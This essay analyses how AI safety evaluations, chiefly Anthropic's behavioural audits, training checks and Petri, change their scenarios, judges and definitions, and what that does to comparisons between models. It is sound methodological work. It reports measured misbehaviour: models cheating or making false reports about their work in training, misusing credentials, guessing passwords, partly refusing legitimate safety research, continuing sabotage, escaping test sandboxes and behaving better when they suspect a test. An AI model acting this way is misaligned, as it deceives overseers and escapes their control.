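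| Claude Opus 4.8 (May 2026) | about 1,300 | 2,600 | 42 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) | about 2,100 | about 4,100 | 60 |

Anthropic describes the May audit as the same version it used for Mythos Preview. But it also mentions adding 23 scenarios that begin with real sessions from inside the company, and the totals suggest it added more. "The same version" therefore seems to mean the same general method, not the same items.

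Adding new scenarios can change a model's average even if its behaviour stays the same. Mythos Preview scored about 1.4 for misaligned behaviour. If it averaged 1.8 on 950 new, more tempting scenarios, its overall average across all 2,100 scenarios would be 1.58. The error bars in the charts wouldn't show this shift, because they cover only random variation.

The definitions of some measures changed, but their names stayed the same. In May, sycophancy meant unprompted "excessive praise or validation of bad ideas". In September it meant excessive "praise, agreement, or contrition", so a model that apologises too much now counts as sycophantic. The May audit had one measure for help with military-grade weapons. By September, that measure covered only conventional weapons. Biological, chemical, nuclear and explosive weapons each had a separate measure. A model that helped with chemical weapons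 but not with conventional ones could therefore get a better score on the military measure in September than in May.

Evaluation awareness changed more. In both cards, the audit measures only suspicions of being tested that a model puts into words. The November card for Mythos 5.2 uses a different measure, in which an auditor looks for such suspicions inside the model with interpretability tools and a judge rates how far they affected its choices. According to cheema, the share of transcripts above the cut-off was 32% for Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2. These four figures may be comparable with each other, but not with the earlier scores for stated suspicions.

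The rise in test awareness also makes other comparisons harder to interpret, since models may behave better when they recognise a test. cheema complains that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of whether awareness made Mythos 5.2 behave better or worse, or by how much.

### New auditors and a new judge

In May, Anthropic used two auditors, Mythos Preview and a "helpful-only" version of Opus 4.7 without safeguards. It expected the helpful-only model to be especially good at drawing out misuse. In September, it replaced both with Mythos 5 and a helpful-only version of Mythos 5. Sessions from an auditor used in both months could have helped link the two versions of the audit.

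The May card is less clear about the judge. Its text mentions a separate judge model, but the chart captions say that both auditors conducted and scored the sessions. In September, the judge was Mythos 5, which was also one of the models in the charts, so it presumably scored its own transcripts. If it scores its own style more favourably, Mythos 5.1's improvement over Mythos 5 was larger than the charts show.

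Anthropic compared the results from the two May auditors and found that they generally agreed. Switching auditors never turned a significant advantage for one model into a significant advantage for the other. This supports claims about which model did better, but it is weaker evidence about the size of a difference, because a large advantage with one auditor could be close to zero with the other without counting as a reversal.

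The auditor also determines which sessions count toward one measure, the model's susceptibility to "prefill". The judge scores this only if the auditor has written harmful turns in the model's voice. An auditor that uses this technique more often, or in different scenarios, changes which sessions are included in the average.

### Are older models tested again?

Anthropic seems to rerun recent models instead of copying their scores from earlier cards. The charts in the Opus 4.8 card average over about 2,600 sessions per model, including Mythos Preview, which had only 2,300 sessions in its own audit. The September charts average over about 4,100 sessions per model. Rerunning means that old and new models are tested on the same scenarios, which is necessary to support a claim such as "a slight regression".

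But the reruns cover only a few recent models. Anthropic compares Mythos 5.1 mainly with Opus 5, Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5, all released within the previous three months. For older models, it has to rely on earlier versions of the audit. In May, Anthropic wrote that models were saying more often than before that they suspected a test, but "to our best understanding" less often than Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 had. The hedge is appropriate because the comparison spans different versions of the audit.

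Readers can't easily check whether a model's score has changed from one card to the next, because the cards present audit scores in charts, and many of the vertical axes stop short of the maximum score of 10. The written descriptions are easier to follow. When Mythos 5 came out in June, Anthropic called its level of misaligned behaviour low and similar to that of Opus 4.8. In July, Opus 5 did better than both on a variety of measures. In September, Mythos 5.1 did better than Mythos 5 but slightly worse than Opus 5. These descriptions are consistent, but they only rank the models and don't show whether Mythos 5's score stayed the same.

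Printed numbers would make this easy to check. The Opus 4.8 card includes some from the UK AI Security Institute, which tested whether models would undermine AI safety research:

| | Opus 4.7 | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partly refused legitimate safety research | 13.7% | 33.3% | 14.1% |
| Continued sabotage that had already begun | 0% | 7% | 1% |
| Told real use from synthetic copies of the same tasks | 68% | 79% | 79% |

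If a later card gave a different figure for Opus 4.7, a reader would know that the test had changed or that the result was noisy.

Three weeks after the Mythos 5.1 card, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) announced the best audit scores of any model to date. It also reported that the company had broadened its alignment testing to cover longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios modelled on real incidents. *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks* (Franzen, 2026) puts the audit at roughly 2,000 scenarios, about the same number as before. The claim of a record is well supported for the models that Anthropic ran on the same scenarios, but for other models it depends on comparing scores across versions of the audit.

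### Shared tasks and a single judge

Anthropic uses a more careful design to compare its models' behavior during training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks in many simulated environments and receives a reward for success. Some models cheat to get the reward or misreport what they did. Each model trains in a different mix of environments, so a change in the overall rate of cheating or misreporting could come from the model or from the mix.

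Anthropic therefore measured false reports both in each model's full mix of environments and in the environments that the earliest models had also used. The shared environments work as anchor items. A single judge model scored the training episodes of every model since Opus 4.6, which came out in February. For cheating, that judge was Opus 4.8, released in May, so Anthropic apparently had it re-judge stored episodes from older models, as the previous section recommended.

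In the shared environments, the rate of false reports fell from 0.59% for Opus 4.6 to 0.18% for Mythos 5.1. The environments and the judge were the same, so neither can explain the fall. But the models trained in these environments, so later models may have learned to behave well there without improving as much elsewhere.

The choice of environments had a large effect on some results:

| Measure and model | Shared environments | Full training mix |
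|---|---|---|
| False reports about its own work, Opus 4.6 | 0.59% | about 0.45% |
| Misuse of credentials, Mythos 5.1 | No cases | 0.43% |

The second row shows that anchor items can miss a problem. In the older environments, which serve as the anchors, Mythos 5.1 never searched for or used passwords and other credentials that it shouldn't have had. In its full mix, which included newer environments, it did so in 0.43% of episodes. But an evaluator who looked only at the full mix might have concluded that Mythos 5.1 was worse than older models.

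Running old models on new tasks can show whether a behaviour is new. Anthropic did this for password guessing, a related behaviour, after noticing that some training tasks had rewarded it. It gave Mythos 5.1 and its other production models tasks behind a login screen but no credentials. Every model tried to guess the password on every task. The behaviour was therefore not new with Mythos 5.1, and the older environments had probably just given models few opportunities for it.

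Anthropic used a similar comparison to study how often models think about who or what will grade their work. It had Opus 5 attempt the same tasks as Mythos 5.1, drawn from 16 coding environments, and used one judge for both. The two models mentioned graders at similar rates. Without the new attempts by Opus 5, a high rate for Mythos 5.1 could have looked like a new problem.

### Why Anthropic keeps changing the audit

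Realism is one reason. In May, Anthropic asked Opus 4.8 to judge how likely each of a set of transcripts was to be a synthetic test. The transcripts came from the audit and from 89 real internal sessions. The model easily recognised the fully simulated sessions but had more trouble with sessions in which it worked on a real, isolated computer through Anthropic's coding tool. Anthropic calls this an encouraging sign that the real computer makes a test harder to recognise, but notes that these sessions consisted almost entirely of text copied from real work, which may explain why they looked real.

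A session that begins with a copy of a real transcript contains the words and decisions of the model that produced it. Anthropic uses such transcripts sparingly, partly because they look unnatural to a newer model. An unchanged transcript may therefore become less realistic with each model generation, which would make it a weaker anchor item for comparisons over time than it appears.

The way Anthropic selects these sessions can also favour new models. Some scenarios continue real sessions in which a model did something reckless. Suppose Opus 4.7 often deletes files when a disk is full, and Opus 4.8 often deletes them when a test fails. If the scenarios come from Opus 4.7's worst sessions, they will contain many full disks and few failed tests, and Opus 4.8 will look more careful even if it is equally reckless. Rerunning Opus 4.7 wouldn't remove this bias, because the scenarios would still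 focus on its weakness. Anthropic acknowledges that such a bias would most likely appear in its measures of reckless behaviour.

Evaluations also change because models gain new abilities. As models became better at escaping the isolated computers used for testing, Anthropic added scenarios and three measures for that risk. It also listed seven blind spots in the audit, including very long tasks, work alongside other AI agents, conversations in languages other than English, and tasks that are impossible without breaking the rules. Three weeks later, the Opus 5.5 announcement addressed two of these, long tasks and impossible tasks. According to the outline in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), by November impossible tasks had their own section in the system card, and the audit had a new test of whether models publish harmful code to public software libraries.

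Anthropic also plans to make the auditors more capable as the target models improve, since a weak auditor may stage unconvincing scenarios. This makes sense for finding problems, but it will tend to make the test harder. If a new model scores the same under a stronger auditor, it may have improved.

Keeping a test unchanged also has drawbacks. One of Anthropic's political manipulation tests measures how well a model can run a covert influence campaign. In July, a helpful-only version of Opus 5 was well below the level needed to run such a campaign by itself. In September, a helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 scored within the range that Anthropic associates with its threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called that result inconclusive because the test seemed to be saturated and used simulated people instead of real ones. Anthropic could therefore no longer use the test to tell whether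 a model had crossed the threshold. Later that month, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 summarised that model's result in relative terms, as more capable than Opus 5 and slightly less capable than Mythos 5.1.

### Petri and its three judges

The internal audit is designed for Claude models, and its scenarios are mostly private. To compare Claude with other developers' models, Anthropic uses Petri, which the nonprofit Meridian Labs now maintains. Petri 2.0 had 181 scenarios, and the Petri 3.0 run in the Opus 4.8 card used 346.

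Even if all 181 scenarios were kept unchanged, they would make up only about half of the newer set. That would still be more than enough to link the two versions, given the exam boards' rule of thumb of one fifth. An evaluator could publish two averages, one for the scenarios shared with the previous version and one for the full set, as Anthropic does for training environments.

Meridian Labs and the UK AI Security Institute ran the tests for the Opus 4.8 card, with Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 as auditors. Three judges from different developers (Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) scored every transcript, and Anthropic reports the average of their scores on six measures. Every model was tested on the same 346 scenarios, so the ranking within this run doesn't depend on older scores.

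Averaging over three judges limits the influence of any one developer. If the Claude judge scores Claude models 0.3 points too favourably, the average is off by only 0.1. Averaging also limits the effect of replacing one judge, but between January and May, newer versions replaced all three of Petri's judges. If each new judge is 0.3 points harsher than its predecessor, the average rises by 0.3.

Replacing one judge at a time would avoid this. Suppose three judges give a set of stored transcripts misbehaviour scores of 2.0, 2.2 and 1.8, an average of 2.0. If the evaluator replaces the first judge with one that gives the same transcripts a 2.9, the average rises to 2.3. The other two judges still give 2.2 and 1.8, so their scores provide a continuous series while the evaluator decides how to handle the new judge. This requires publishing each judge's scores separately, because the average alone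 doesn't show which judge's scores changed.

### Grades relative to a reference model

AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, builds a reference model into its grades. An automated evaluator decides which of a model's answers to hazardous prompts violate the benchmark's safety standard. When AILuminate launched in December 2024, most of its grades depended on how a model's violation rate compared with the reference rate:

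| Grade | Violation rate |
|---|---|
| Excellent | Below 0.1% |
| Very Good | Less than half the reference rate |
| Good | 0.5 to 1.5 times the reference rate |
| Fair | 1.5 to 3 times the reference rate |
| Poor | More than 3 times the reference rate |

Every grade except the top one depends on the reference. Suppose the reference rate is 4% and a model violates the standard in 3% of its answers, which earns it a "Good". If MLCommons chose a safer reference with a rate of 1.5%, the same answers would earn a "Fair". Grades are much easier to convert to a new reference than win rates, though, because each violation rate is measured separately. Anyone who knows the model's rate and the new reference rate can work out the new grade.

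Relative grades also cancel some kinds of judge drift, as long as the same judge scores the reference model again. Suppose the true violation rates are 1% for a model and 4% for the reference, a ratio of 0.25, which is graded "Very Good". A judge that misses a fifth of all violations reports 0.8% and 3.2%, which leaves the ratio at 0.25. False alarms don't cancel. A judge that catches every violation but also flags 3% of safe answers reports 4.0% and 6.9%, which raises the ratio to 0.58 and lowers the model's grade to "Good".

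### Recording a change of method

The evaluations differ in which parts their developers keep fixed and how they report changes. The table includes AlpacaEval for comparison because its developers kept the instructions and replaced almost everything else.

| Evaluation | Items fixed? | Judge fixed? | Older models rerun? | Old responses re-judged? | How readers learn of a change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
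| Anthropic's audit | No | Not between cards | Yes, recent ones | Not described | Description in each system card |
| Anthropic's training checks | Partly, through shared environments | Yes, within a comparison | For one measure | Yes | Separate results for shared environments |
| Petri | No | Not between versions | Yes, within a comparison | Not described | Version number |
| AlpacaEval | Yes | No, replaced in 2.0 | Not needed, since answers are stored | Yes | Version number |

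Version numbers are a simple way to show that an evaluation has changed. Readers can tell from the labels not to compare a Petri 3.0 score with a Petri 2.0 score, but the name "automated behavioral audit" is the same in every system card, whether or not the audit has changed. Judges need labels too, because an evaluator can replace them without releasing a new version of the software.

Anthropic keeps dated lists of corrections within individual system cards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 records a change as small as 70.7% to 70.6% on a capability benchmark. In the card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic corrected its description of how it graded another capability benchmark. The original text described a new grading method, but the published scores came from runs that didn't yet use it. Outsiders can't easily detect mistakes like this, and they could lead someone to adjust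 scores for a grading change that hadn't happened.

These lists cover errors in a single document, not changes to the audit between cards, so readers have to find those changes by comparing the cards. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compared that card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google to assess how transparent and verifiable the reporting was. A short table in each card listing the scenarios added and removed, the auditors, the judge and any redefined measures would save outsiders most of this work.

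Another option is to recalculate old scores whenever the method changes. Arena promised to backfill scores in this way when it redefined the signals behind its Agent Arena scores in September and October 2026. Backfilling keeps a series continuous, but only if the operator has stored all the data required to apply the new definitions. It also changes scores that people may already have quoted, so the operator should keep the old values available, with the dates they applied.
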